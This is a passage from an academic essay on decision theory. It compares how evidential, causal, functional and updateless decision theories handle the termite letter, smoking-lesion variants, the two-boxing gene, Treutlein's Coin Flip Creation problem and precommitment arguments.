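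A follower of CDT also refuses, since paying can't remove termites and costs $1,000. But if she and a follower of FDT both refuse and find termites, they disagree about what would have happened if they had not refused. The follower of CDT says that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000, so an infallible predictor would have erred. The follower of FDT says that if she had been going to pay, she would still have had termites but would not have received the letter.

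Yudkowsky points out in *Termite dilemma*, a short restatement of the case, that for someone who refuses to pay, the letter is a free warning about an infestation. A predictor who wants money has no reason to write to such people, except perhaps to build a reputation for honesty that will impress the evidentialists.

### What the owner knows about herself

The tickle defence needs a common cause that works through the agent's beliefs and desires. There is none here, because termites don't affect the owner's beliefs or desires about paying. Her act is informative because the predictor foresaw it and took it into account when deciding whether to write.

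Suppose the owner is 99.9% sure that she will pay. When the letter arrives, she puts the chance of termites at about 1 in 100,000. But if she refuses, the predictor must have foreseen it and written because there were termites. The probability of termites given that she refuses is still 1, so refusing still looks $999,000 worse than paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that ratification doesn't help her either. If her final decision were to pay, she would still regard a last-minute refusal as proof of termites. She would refuse only if she gave paying a probability of zero, which would leave her no other act to evaluate. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a reply from Joyce: a theory is not the correct theory of rational choice if agents who follow it do well only when somebody else has worked out the best act and convinced them that they will perform it.

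Some artificial agents could never be certain in advance of what they will do. One proposed design has the agent do the opposite of anything it can prove it will do. A consistent agent built this way can't prove what it will do, so it can always condition on each of its options. It could know its source code and utility function perfectly and still be unable to tell in advance whether it would pay. But it would know that the prediction was correct, so it would pay.

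This also works with a fallible predictor. When the predictor is right 99% of the time and its errors are unrelated to anything the owner knows, the chance of termites is 50% if she refuses and about 0.01% if she pays. She expects to lose $500,000 by refusing and about $1,100 by paying. She would pay any such predictor that was right more than about 51.3% of the time.

But the condition on the errors matters. Suppose the predictor relies only on the owner's beliefs and desires, and she knows these well enough to work out the prediction. If the prediction was that she would pay, the letter implies that her house has no termites, even if she then refuses, so EDT would recommend refusing. A competent predictor would have realised this, so the prediction must be that she will refuse. The letter therefore implies that her house has termites whether or not she pays. Since paying would no longer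 be good news, she keeps her $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the tickle defence doesn't help the evidentialist "in the slightest". That is true of their problem as stated, where the prediction matches whatever she does. But the defence does help if the predictor knows no more about her coming choice than she can discover by reflecting. Huttegger's evidentialist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem on the same condition. Regarding oneself as choosing a conclusion, which dealt with the cosmic ray, makes no difference here, because the predictor foresees the conclusion too.

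### Two replies for the evidentialist

An evidentialist may accept the verdict. Among owners who received such a letter, as she did, everyone who refused to pay found termites and no one who paid did. She sees no reason to consult the records of owners who received no letter, because their position differs from hers.

The difficulty arises because the predictor chose whom to write to. An owner with termites who would have paid got no letter, so she isn't counted among the payers, and an owner with a clean house who would have refused is missing from the refusers for the same reason. Across all 10,000 houses, termites are equally common among owners who would pay and owners who would refuse, and those who would pay are poorer by an average of $990. An evidentialist can accept this, because she thinks a rational agent should use all her evidence, including the letter. A causalist can't rely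 much on averages either, because the average one-boxer is richer than the average two-boxer. She has to argue from the fact that paying does nothing about termites.

A second reply is that EDT gives the right answer if the agent applies it early enough. Before the predictor has investigated, resolving to refuse is not evidence of termites, so an evidentialist would resolve to refuse to save $990. If she couldn't bind herself, she would pay up to $990 for a filter that destroyed such letters unread, as long as the predictor knew about it.

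This suggests a version of EDT in which the agent always chooses as if she were settling her policy in advance, without updating on what she has observed. *Conditioning on Conditionals*, an essay on this version of the theory, begins from the problem that it is not obvious what such an agent should condition on. The natural candidate is the statement "if the letter comes, I pay", which in elementary logic is true whenever no letter comes or the owner pays. In the table, this statement is true of 9,950 owners, of whom 50 (0.5%) have termites. The corresponding statement about refusing is true of 5,050 owners, of whom 100 (about 2%) have termites. On this reading the policy of paying is still evidence against termites, and the expected losses are about $5,500 for paying and $19,800 for refusing. An evidentialist who conditioned on these statements would pay even without updating on the letter.

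She gets the right result if she conditions on her row of the table, that is, on being an owner who would pay or one who would refuse. The chance of termites is then 1% either way, and she refuses. This agrees with FDT but revises EDT, because she no longer performs the act that would be the best news given everything she knows. The revision also doesn't extend to the smoking lesion. A lesion present from birth may already have influenced any policy a person adopts, so adopting a policy of not smoking would still be good news.

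### Managing the news

Lewis complained that EDT recommends managing the news. According to Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that EDT favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Causalists first made this charge about Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think that the charge is correct but that Newcomb's problem can't establish it, because FDT also recommends taking one box and does not manage the news.

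They point out that a follower of FDT uses the causalist's formula, in which facts that don't depend on the agent keep the same probability whichever act she considers. She differs only in which facts she counts as depending on her, and these include predictions of her decision. She may be wrong about what depends on her, but she doesn't favor or avoid an act merely because of what it would reveal.

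Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail also supports Lewis, and offer their own case, which needs no exotic predictor. Captors have abducted John and tossed a fair coin in private. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Meanwhile, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. It flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails, and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to flash red in any later round. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

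If he is someone who doesn't pay, the red light is a 90% reliable sign of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a red light that he himself arranged in the first. If he saw red in both rounds, the second light adds no information and the chance of torture is 90%. If he saw green and then red, the two signals cancel out and the chance is 50%. Because he can't tell which of these has happened, his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore better news, so under EDT he should pay.

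Some philosophers would reject this calculation because they hold that evidence about where one is in time can't by itself change the probabilities of facts about the world. On their view, John learns from the light only that he sees red at least once, and the probability of torture is about 84% whether he pays or not. Isaacs and Levinstein answer with a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. The two flashes then always look different, so the disagreement no longer affects the result. If John sees a dim red light, the probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. Even if he has to pay in both rounds, EDT recommends paying as long as avoiding torture is worth a little over $60 to him.

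Suppose 2,000 people in John's position never pay and another 2,000 always do. The captors torture 1,000 in each group, so paying doesn't reduce torture. Among those who don't pay, 1,000 see a dim red light at some point, and 900 of them (90%) are due for torture. Among those who pay, 1,090 see one, and 945 of them (about 87%) are due for torture. The percentage is lower among payers because more people who won't be tortured see the light.

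Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns its customers a day before each migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings, so that each warning is less depressing. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false warnings, since they don't change the risk of a migraine. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid the fee, and John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

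Followers of CDT and FDT keep their money. FDT counts the link between John's choices in the two rounds, since the same procedure produces both, but neither choice affects how the coin landed. Similarly, in the termite letter case, the procedure's output changes how often the letter arrives but not whether there are termites.

An evidentialist may answer that many sensible people pay to avoid information. The homeowner who would buy a letter filter is one. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss another, who pays $1 not to learn what is in Newcomb's opaque box because she knows that she would take both boxes if she found out. They regard this as less damaging to EDT because the payment stops her from later making a choice that she now thinks is a mistake. John has no later choice to protect. They agree with Ahmed that EDT doesn't recommend the most blatant way of managing the news, taking a pill that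 makes one believe everything is fine, but they think John's payment is foolish for much the same reason that taking the pill would be.

They add that John's case weakens an argument evidentialists often use, that one-boxers end up rich and causalists don't. In his case, people who pay are tortured just as often and also lose their money. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a series of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT, but he draws a more modest lesson, observing that for almost any two theories, someone can construct a case in which one does better on average than the other. The reason John loses his dollar is therefore more revealing than the loss itself, since even by his own beliefs, he has done nothing to make torture less likely.

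Isaacs and Levinstein say the tickle defence plainly can't help, because what matters is John's choice and not any feeling that precedes it. They allow that ratification would probably change the verdict, but they reject it because it sometimes rules out every available act. Their claim about the tickle defence requires some correlation between his two choices to remain once he has taken account of everything he knows about himself, though they note that he needn't be completely certain that the choices match. If John knew he was a steady non-payer, and thought a sudden urge to pay would be a lapse confined to the present round, paying would give him no evidence about the other round, and EDT would let him keep his dollar.

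## When the common cause selects the decision procedure

In the cases so far, no common cause determined the agent's decision procedure. The lesion gave her a taste for smoking, and the termite letter reached her because a predictor had chosen his readers. A lesion, a gene or a creator might instead determine how she decides. Her act would then be evidence about that cause even if she knew her own desires. A follower of FDT would also face a difficulty, because she treats the output of her procedure as what she controls, and she would have to work out whether the cause of her procedure depends on that output.

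### A lesion that changes how people decide

Nozick described a case like this in 1969, and according to Neal he seems to have found it as plausible as the medical cases in which the common cause acts on desire. Eells and Ahmed both rejected it.

Ahmed argues that a lesion that causes smoking should also make people smoke more if they have never heard that smoking is a sign of it. But these people would make the same choice under EDT as under CDT, because they know of no correlation between smoking and the lesion. A lesion that merely turned its carriers into causal decision theorists would therefore leave these people's smoking unchanged. Ahmed concludes that the lesion must act in some way that doesn't involve the decision rule.

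Eells argued that an agent's probabilities and utilities settle which act is rational for her, whether or not she has a lesion. A common cause can therefore change what a rational person believes and wants, but not the rule she applies.

Neal replies that Eells needs everyone in the story to have got decision theory right, and that being sensible and doing their best isn't enough. The long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that, whichever side is wrong, many people make mistakes about decision theory and "persist in these mistakes for decades, despite careful thought". Neal also notes that Ahmed himself, when discussing the prisoner's dilemma, allowed that a common cause might affect how people deliberate.

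Neal replies to Ahmed with a story in which everyone knows about the correlation. Everyone once believed, without good reason, that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it. Everyone wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some refrained. Researchers later found that the correlation was real, but a randomized trial found no difference in cancer rates between people assigned to smoke and people assigned not to. Interviews found no difference between smokers and non-smokers in what they believed or wanted. Everyone now knows all of this. The only explanation left is that some factor affects both how people decide and whether they get cancer. Neal admits that the story is implausible, but thinks it is not much less plausible than the usual one.

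Suppose half of a population has the lesion, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of the others reason as causal decision theorists do and smoke, while everyone else refrains. Then 90% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 10% of non-smokers. With the payoffs of the standard case, smoking is worth $109,000 to an evidentialist and refraining is worth $892,000. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because everyone craves cigarettes and so her own craving is no evidence about whether she has the lesion.

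If she is sure she reasons as an evidentialist, and the lesion affects smoking only through people's decision rules, then her chance of having it is 10% whether she smokes or not, and she may as well smoke. But if all evidentialists knew they were evidentialists, they would all smoke, and the correlation would disappear. It can last only among people who don't know which rule they follow or who apply their rule badly. Neal allows for such people, since he says a person may use a decision rule unconsciously.

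*Common Causes and Decision Theory* (Eells and Sober, 1986) defends EDT without Eells's earlier assumption that a common cause screens off its effects from one another. It relies instead on assumptions about rational deliberation. If those assumptions rule out mistakes about decision theory, Neal's reply to Eells also applies to this later defence.

Neal thinks that the agent should still smoke. He compares her to someone who notices that people she considers rational get cancer more often than those she considers irrational, perhaps because a gene affects both thinking and health. He doubts that this person could protect herself by doing things she considers irrational, or even that trying to would make sense. A healthy non-smoker might ask a smoker with cancer why she is dying if she is so clever. She could answer that she had the lesion through no fault of her own. Neal concedes that her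 argument would be weaker if she told the non-smoker that he could have done better, because a person without the lesion would have needed an unusual effort to see that smoking was the better choice.

Neal then challenges evidentialists to explain why they would smoke when the lesion affects desires but not when it affects the rule. They can answer that the agent's knowledge of her desires makes her act uninformative about the lesion only in the first case. But this answer confirms his suspicion that the tickle defence is not why most people would smoke. Smoking is harmless in both cases, so anyone who decides on that basis will smoke in both.

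An agent who follows FDT also smokes, if she accepts Levinstein and Soares's view that a lesion can affect whether a brain runs a certain function but not what the function returns. Suppose she runs the procedure that carriers usually run. If it returned "refrain", carriers would still usually run it and would still get cancer. She can infer from running this procedure that she probably has the lesion, but she would have the same reason to worry whichever answer it returned.

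### A gene for taking both boxes

The predictor in Newcomb's problem could use a gene instead of a model of the agent. Pollock (2010), in *A Resource-Bounded Agent Addresses the Newcomb Problem*, defends a form of causal decision theory by asking how the predictor makes the prediction. In Neal's account of the argument, the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one inclining people to take one box and the other to take both. The agent can take a genetic test before choosing. Once she knows her variant, she knows what is in box B, and Pollock thinks everyone will agree that she should then take both boxes. Since she would do this whatever the test showed, he argues that she should also do it without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 to be tested.

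Ahmed replies that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her act is evidence of what is in the box only before it. What her act causes is the same in both problems, so anyone who assumes that the change in evidence makes no difference is assuming that EDT is false.

Neal raises a similar question about his own story. He thinks an evidentialist would pay a small sum to find out whether she had the lesion and then smoke whatever the answer, which he considers clearly irrational. But what she would pay depends on how she expects to choose. Suppose that 99% of people with each variant of Pollock's gene choose as it inclines them, that the variants are equally common, and that taking the test is not evidence of having either variant. An evidentialist who is already nearly sure that she will take one box is about 99% sure that box B is full. Being tested and then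 taking both boxes is worth $991,000 to her, less the fee, against $990,000 for taking one box untested, so she pays the $500. If she is undecided and gives box B an even chance of being full, being tested and then taking both boxes is worth only $501,000. Taking one box untested is still worth $990,000, so she refuses even a free test. Neal's charge is therefore correct only for an evidentialist who has nearly made up her mind, but an undecided evidentialist's refusal of a free test is no easier to defend.

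Pollock also points out that if the variants are equally common, well-informed people who take both boxes will receive $501,000 on average. Neal objects that if they can expect this, the predictor has no skill at predicting them, and the story is no longer a Newcomb problem.

In Caspar Oesterheld's version, the *two-boxing gene*, a study shows that most people who take both boxes in problems like this one have a certain gene and that people who take one box lack it. Oesterheld doesn't specify how the gene works. The predictor has looked only at the agent's DNA, without modelling her thinking, and has put $1,000,000 in box B if she lacks the gene. Oesterheld expected most of his readers to take one box, and asked how this problem differed from Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, in which they would disregard the gene. The causal diagrams are the same if an empty box replaces the abscess and taking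 the extra $1,000 replaces chewing gum.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), replied on its behalf. UDT is a forerunner of FDT, and its followers choose a policy without first updating on what they have observed. Dai argued that the answer depends on how the predictor came to look at that gene. If UDT's procedure returns "one box", the only genes correlated with taking both boxes are those that produce a compulsion or some other way of deciding. If it returns "both boxes", the genes that lead people to follow UDT are also correlated with taking both boxes. The agent's procedure therefore helps determine which genes count as two-boxing genes.

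For example, suppose 400 people in a population of 1,000 have a gene that makes them follow UDT, another 100 have a gene that makes them take both boxes without thinking, and the remaining 500 take one box out of habit. The predictor searches for the gene that is most common among two-boxers and leaves box B empty for anyone who has it. If the 400 take both boxes, he finds their gene, and each of them gets $1,000. They should take one box instead, because he then finds the other group's gene and each of the 400 gets $1,000,000.

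Now suppose that he picks one of 20,000 human genes at random and leaves box B empty for anyone who has it. The chance that he picks the gene of the 400 is 1 in 20,000 whatever they do. The same boxes will be full either way, so taking both is better by $1,000. Dai would still take both boxes even if the agent learned that the randomly picked gene happens to be correlated with taking both. An evidentialist who learned this would take one box.

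Dai thinks the chewing-gum case resembles the random version, because no process searched for a gene correlated with chewing gum and then gave its carriers abscesses. Oesterheld objected that the predictor in his story always reads the two-boxing gene, just as the body always reads the gene that causes abscesses. He also asked why the agent couldn't, by not chewing gum, change which genes people like her carry. Dai's distinction suggests an answer to both points. People's choices can affect which gene counts as "the two-boxing gene", and so which gene a predictor reads if he picks it by that name, but they can't affect what a particular gene does to the throat.

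### The Coin Flip Creation problem

Treutlein (2017), in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, tries to remove this ambiguity with a case in which the common cause explicitly affects how the agent decides. An infallible, honest predictor presents the agent with the two boxes and tells her that it created her after flipping a coin. If the coin landed heads, the predictor created someone who would take one box in this very problem and put $1,000,000 in box B. If it landed tails, the predictor created someone who would take both boxes and left box B empty. The agent doesn't know how the predictor did this. It may have installed EDT or CDT, or added a single fixed rule to an ordinary human brain.

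If the agent takes one box, the coin certainly landed heads and she gets $1,000,000. If she takes both, it certainly landed tails and she gets $1,000. So an evidentialist takes one box. Treutlein adds that the correlation needn't be perfect, and with these payoffs it can be as weak as in Newcomb's problem.

A causal decision theorist holds the chance of heads at one half, because nothing she does affects a coin that landed before she existed. She values one box at 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 and both boxes at 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, so she takes both. Treutlein expects followers of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory to take both, and a follower of FDT does too if her diagram has no arrow from her procedure to the coin, which doesn't compute her decision or anything else.

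Treutlein objects that anyone who reasons this way must have been made after the coin landed tails, and will find box B empty. The $501,000 also includes a 50% chance of taking both boxes and finding $1,000,000 in one of them, which the predictor has made impossible. In an exchange with a commenter, Treutlein says that causal reasoning combines states of the world with acts the agent would never perform in them, whereas an evidentialist compares only histories that could happen.

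It isn't clear that evidentialists gain much from this. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic agent performs only one of its possible acts, so any theory that compares acts must evaluate some that the agent will not perform. Given a sufficiently accurate description of the agent, those acts have probability zero, and EDT leaves their expected value undefined. An evidentialist can compare taking one box with taking both only while she doesn't know which kind of agent she is.

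UDT is harder to apply here. Before the coin lands, the agent has only an even chance of becoming either kind of agent, so choosing a policy in advance seems to be no use. Treutlein quotes a description of UDT in which an agent who follows it disregards anything that a lesion or a creator has already written into her code. Treutlein thinks this is a mistake. If the agent rewrites her own code, that is also a physical event with earlier causes, and those causes may have affected the boxes too.

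In Version 2 of the problem, the predictor flips the coin and makes the agent as before, but then simulates her decision, filling box B if the simulated agent takes one box and leaving it empty if she takes both. The coin still determines what she does, so heads still goes with one box and $1,000,000, and tails with two boxes and $1,000. No one could tell from a list of the coin flips, choices and payments in many such cases which version had produced it.

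In both versions, the evidentialist takes one box and the causal decision theorist takes two. A follower of FDT may choose differently in the two versions. In Version 2, her diagram has an arrow from her procedure's output to the simulation and another from the simulation to the box, so she takes one box and expects $1,000,000. Treutlein finds it confusing that the best choice should differ when every correlation is the same.

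Defenders of FDT already treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently, although the two share a probability table, so this will not surprise them. But they can usually point to a real difference between a lesion and a predictor. Here, the same predictor makes the same agent with the same guarantee whether or not there is a simulation, and the simulation only reveals what the predictor has already arranged. Anyone who thinks the simulation gives the agent a reason to take one box should be able to explain why the predictor's earlier knowledge of her choice did not.

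### Whether an installed act is a choice

Many people respond to the Coin Flip Creation problem by saying that its agent has no choice. A commenter on Treutlein's post develops the point with a story about three gurus, who teach EDT, CDT and a theory like FDT to any orphans left in their care. The predictor flips the coin six times, gets three heads and three tails, and gives each guru one heads child and one tails child.

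The causal decision theorist's pupils both try to take both boxes. The child made after tails succeeds, while the other mysteriously finds that she has taken one box and won $1,000,000. The evidentialist's pupils both try to take one box, but the child made after tails finds herself taking both. Each guru's pair of pupils, including the last, receives $1,001,000 in total. The commenter concludes that the children's acts did not always match their intentions, so it is a mistake to credit EDT with the success of the children made after heads.

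Treutlein replies that a guru who changed how a child decides would break the correlation that the story stipulates. If the story holds, the predictor has allowed for the gurus. A child made after tails might find the evidentialist's lessons unconvincing, and would take both boxes without feeling that they had failed. On this version, how the coin landed determines which guru can persuade a child. The pupils who accept EDT are all rich, but not because a guru taught it to them.

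Treutlein suggests that the same question arises in an ordinary Newcomb problem where the prediction is ten years old and the agent has since studied with a guru. She would feel as free as if the predictor had made it ten minutes ago. The commenter answers that this depends on what the predictor predicted. If the predictor worked out how she would have responded to the ordinary problem ten years ago, she should now take both boxes, because the prediction no longer depends on how she decides. If the predictor took account of what she would learn in the meantime, the prediction still depends on how she decides, and she should take one box.

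In a 2022 post, *No, EDT Did Not Get It Right All Along*, Heighn argues that Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation problem is of little value to decision theory. He thinks the useful question is which procedure an agent should run. This question makes sense in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor may have simulated the procedure and filled the box accordingly. In Coin Flip Creation, the coin flip has already determined the procedure. An agent who follows FDT must have been created after tails, and she gets $1,000 instead of nothing by taking both boxes. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have created someone who did not follow FDT. Heighn concludes that FDT can't be blamed for a mistake in either case.

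A commenter on Heighn's post argues that this problem differs from ordinary cases, in which we can imagine the agent asking a reader what to do and then doing it. Here, the predictor has made sure that the agent will ignore the advice. On this view, the problem restricts the agent much more than determinism alone would, since a deterministic agent can still respond to reasons.

Treutlein anticipated part of this objection, arguing that physics settles what everyone does, and that our choices in Newcomb's problem are as settled as those of the agent the predictor made. Pollock suggests that if a predictor relies on some property that holds even for careful reasoners, that property may force a person to take one box. Neal's reply is much the same as Treutlein's: if the property does force her, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it.

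Determinism is a poor reason to dismiss the problem. Heighn and the commenters have a better reason if the predictor added a fixed rule to an ordinary brain, because the agent may then deliberate, but the rule determines what she does whatever she concludes. As in the case where a cosmic ray makes someone act against her decision, no one, evidentialist or not, can give her useful advice. The objection is much weaker if the predictor installed EDT instead. Someone made after heads would then weigh the evidence, conclude that one box was better, and take one box for that reason.

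However, an installed theory raises the problem of self-knowledge again. Suppose the coin influences her act only by determining which theory she has, and she sometimes slips and does the opposite of what that theory recommends. If she knows that she follows EDT and that the predictor installed EDT only after heads, she already knows that box B is full. Taking both boxes would be a slip, and because slips are independent of the coin, it would not be evidence of tails. EDT therefore tells her to take both boxes, which makes it the wrong theory to install in someone who must take one. Treutlein's story is consistent only if the agent doesn't know her own theory well enough to infer this, or if the predictor's guarantee covers her act however it comes about. The same condition separated the termite letter that defeats self-knowledge from the one that doesn't.

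### What taking one box implies

A commenter who had worked on formal models of UDT gave Treutlein a different answer. He said that if the agent cares only about her own money, UDT takes one box in the Coin Flip Creation problem, because one can prove from the problem description that an agent who takes one box finds the money.

These models use proofs instead of diagrams. *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a small example, in which a program tries to get a payoff of 10 by considering its possible acts in order. For each act, it checks whether there is a proof in ordinary arithmetic that if it performs the act, the payoff is 10. It performs the first act that passes the test, or a default act if none does. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes an agent that can compare any number of payoffs. The agent and its world are both computer programs, and the agent has the source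 code of both. It can also consult an oracle that reveals whether a statement has a proof. For every act, the agent looks for a provable statement of the form "if I do this, my payoff is such-and-such", then picks the act with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the world's code fills box B by running the agent's program. That code alone implies that the payoff is $1,000,000 if the program returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "both boxes." The agent therefore takes one box, without using a diagram or a notion of cause.

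In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so an agent that could prove it would take both boxes could also prove that if it took one box, it would get $42, or any other sum. The design avoids this problem by having the agent immediately perform any act it can prove it won't perform, the same device that kept some artificial agents uncertain of their own choices in the termite case.

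The commenter applies this approach to Treutlein's problem. According to the description, anyone who takes one box was made after heads, and box B is full if the coin landed heads. Taking one box therefore implies a payoff of $1,000,000, and taking both implies $1,000, as in Newcomb's problem. The proof doesn't depend on whether a simulation or a coin determined the box's contents, so this agent takes one box in both versions.

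Treutlein asked whether one could also prove in the smoking lesion that an agent who doesn't smoke is less likely to have the lesion. The commenter would answer only if someone restated the problem with a predictor and specified what the agent cared about. If one could prove this, a proof-based agent might lose the combination of verdicts that makes FDT attractive. If smoking is merely correlated with the lesion in a population, the agent can't prove anything about itself from the correlation, which therefore gives it no reason to refrain. But Yudkowsky and Soares's evidentialist used a model in which everyone who smokes has the lesion and no one who refrains does. If that were part of the description of the world, and not just a record of what other people did, the agent could prove "if I refrain, I don't have the lesion" and would refrain, as an evidentialist would.

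Vladimir Nesov, who contributed to the proof-based model, reached the same verdict on the Coin Flip Creation problem in another way. An agent whose procedure returns "one box" can't exist in a world where the coin landed tails, since the predictor would have made someone else there. The agent's decision therefore settles which of the two worlds it lives in, and the world with the full box seems slightly better. Nesov accepts the odd consequence that an agent who learned how the coin had landed should do whatever the predictor made agents do after that result, even though it would know what was in the box. His reason is that an agent with that policy can exist in both worlds.

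This reasoning depends on whose money the agent cares about. Treutlein imagines replacing the coin with a quantum event, so that heads and tails occur in equally many worlds. Half of the agents created this way take one box and get $1,000,000, and the other half take both and get $1,000. If the agent cares about all of them equally, it has no reason to prefer either choice. If it cares only about itself, EDT still recommends one box. The commenter and Nesov likewise say that an altruistic agent would be indifferent.

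The table gives the value of each choice in the original version of the problem, before the predictor adds a simulation:

| How the agent evaluates a choice | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the act, as in EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Holds the chance of heads at one half, as in CDT and in FDT with no arrow to the coin | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Finds what the act provably implies | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
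| Asks in which world its procedure would run, and cares only about itself | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Asks the same, and cares equally about whomever the predictor makes | $500,500 | $500,500 |

Treutlein suspects that if UDT takes account of where an agent's procedure runs, it may agree with a version of EDT that doesn't update on observations. He tests this on the cosmic ray case. Suppose agents who follow UDT choose the better option only when a ray has struck them. An agent who reasons like Nesov might conclude that if it chose that option, it would exist only in worlds where it was damaged, and so choose the worse one. Treutlein would welcome the agreement because EDT seems easier to formalise, but it would be a serious problem for defenders of FDT, since one of the reasons for preferring FDT was that it avoided this mistake.

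She can resist by asking how the predictor matched procedures to the coin. If the predictor chose a procedure for the heads agent because it returned "one box", the predictor must have worked out what it returns, so the original version already contained something like a simulation. Had the procedure returned "both boxes", the predictor would have kept it for tails. Which agents run the procedure therefore depends on its output, as it did when Dai's predictor searched for the gene most common among two-boxers. Neal's lesion is different because no one chose it for what its carriers would decide. If their procedure had told them to refrain, they would still have had the lesion and the cancer. So a follower of FDT could smoke in Neal's story and still take one box in Treutlein's.

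To arrive at one box, however, she needs more than the rule of setting her procedure's output and recalculating whatever lies downstream. The output affects which agents run her procedure, but the coin isn't downstream of it, so the chance of heads stays at one half. She also has to count only the worlds in which her procedure runs. Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to formalise this kind of theory, one using graphical models and the other a search for proofs. Both can recommend one box in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box depend on the output by any standard. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, the graph without an arrow to the coin recommends both boxes and the proof recommends one, so "depends on what the procedure returns" does not yet have a single meaning.

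## Reasons for and against treating the two kinds of correlation differently

Defenders of FDT disagree about a creator who flips a coin, but they agree that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion because the prediction depends on what the agent's procedure returns and the lesion does not. Evidentialists would have the agent count both correlations, and causalists would have her ignore both. Since the two problems have the same probabilities and payoffs, a defender of FDT has to explain why this difference should affect what a rational agent does.

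### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat an argument from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. Someone offers a causal decision theorist two contracts. One binds her to take only box B and takes effect before the prediction. The other binds her not to smoke and takes effect before any cancer has spread. The argument runs:

1. She would pay for the contract about the boxes. Without it, the predictor expects her to take both, and her expected payoff is $11,000. With it, her expected payoff is $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000.
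2. She would refuse the contract about smoking even if it were free, because it would cost her $1,000 worth of pleasure and leave her chance of cancer unchanged.
3. If the problems were alike in everything that matters to choice, she would treat the contracts alike.
4. The problems therefore differ in something that matters to choice.

A causalist can't dismiss this as managing the news, because the first contract makes a full box more likely. But she can reply that signing a contract and choosing a box are different acts at different times. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, agrees that anyone who can still influence the prediction should arrange to take one box. He points out that the agent in Newcomb's problem can't influence it, since the choice comes long after the prediction.

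To get from the contract to the choice, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to behave as if one had. They argue that binding takes foresight and often money, and that an agent can do without both by acting as she would have bound herself to act. They also think the correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that its followers stop using it in future problems of this kind. Some causalists, including Joyce, accept that consequence.

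The further premise is open to doubt. If an eccentric paid people to believe that the Earth is flat, it might be rational to take a pill that produced the belief, but the belief would still be irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such comparisons that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for what they do, regardless of their reasoning.

The argument doesn't persuade an evidentialist, because step 2 describes only what a causalist would do. The evidentialist signs both contracts if the lesion also influences which contracts people sign.

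The contracts also don't cover exactly the correlations that FDT counts. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently adopt the same decision theory. A follower of FDT in one species who knew this would count the other species' choices as depending on her procedure. But no contract she signed, however early, would affect those choices, so a causalist would have no reason to sign one. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, the agent doesn't exist until the coin lands, so she can't sign a contract beforehand.

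The argument more directly supports a family of theories that Schwarz describes, in which agents choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to perform. The family includes FDT, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and Christopher Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory.

### Payoff by act and payoff by procedure

Another argument for treating the two kinds of correlation differently compares groups of people who follow different procedures. Suppose that half of any group has the lesion, whatever procedure its members follow, and that everyone enjoys smoking. Half of each group will then escape cancer, since carriers have a 1% chance of escaping it and everyone else has a 99% chance. If the group's procedure returns "smoke", its members average $501,000. If it returns "refrain", they average $500,000. In Newcomb's problem, a group whose procedure returns "one box"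 averages $990,000, and a group whose procedure returns "both boxes" averages $11,000. Switching from "both boxes" to "one box" therefore makes a group's members $979,000 richer on average, while switching from "smoke" to "refrain" makes them $1,000 poorer.

Evidentialists have their own comparison, known as the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. One-boxers receive more on average than two-boxers, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price 2011) defends this argument, and defenders of FDT are sympathetic to it too. But it seems to apply equally well to the smoking lesion. In the population used earlier to illustrate the tickle defence, 82% of smokers and 18% of non-smokers had the lesion. On the usual payoffs, the smokers average $187,400 and the non-smokers $813,600. Anyone who takes one box because one-boxers end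 up rich therefore needs to explain why they wouldn't also give up smoking because non-smokers live longer.

The defender of FDT replies that we should compare procedures rather than acts. An evidentialist can object that the defender's groups lack the correlation that made the problem interesting. Half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers in them have the lesion, so an evidentialist who lived among them would smoke too. She can also object that $501,000 is a poor forecast for someone in the original population, where smokers average far less. FDT's figures match what one-boxers and two-boxers receive in Newcomb's problem, but they don't match what smokers and non-smokers receive in the lesion case.

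A case by Joyce allows both comparisons within one population. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where Levinstein and Soares call it Murder Lesion, an agent is aiming a gun at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30 because it enrages him, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while one in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit.

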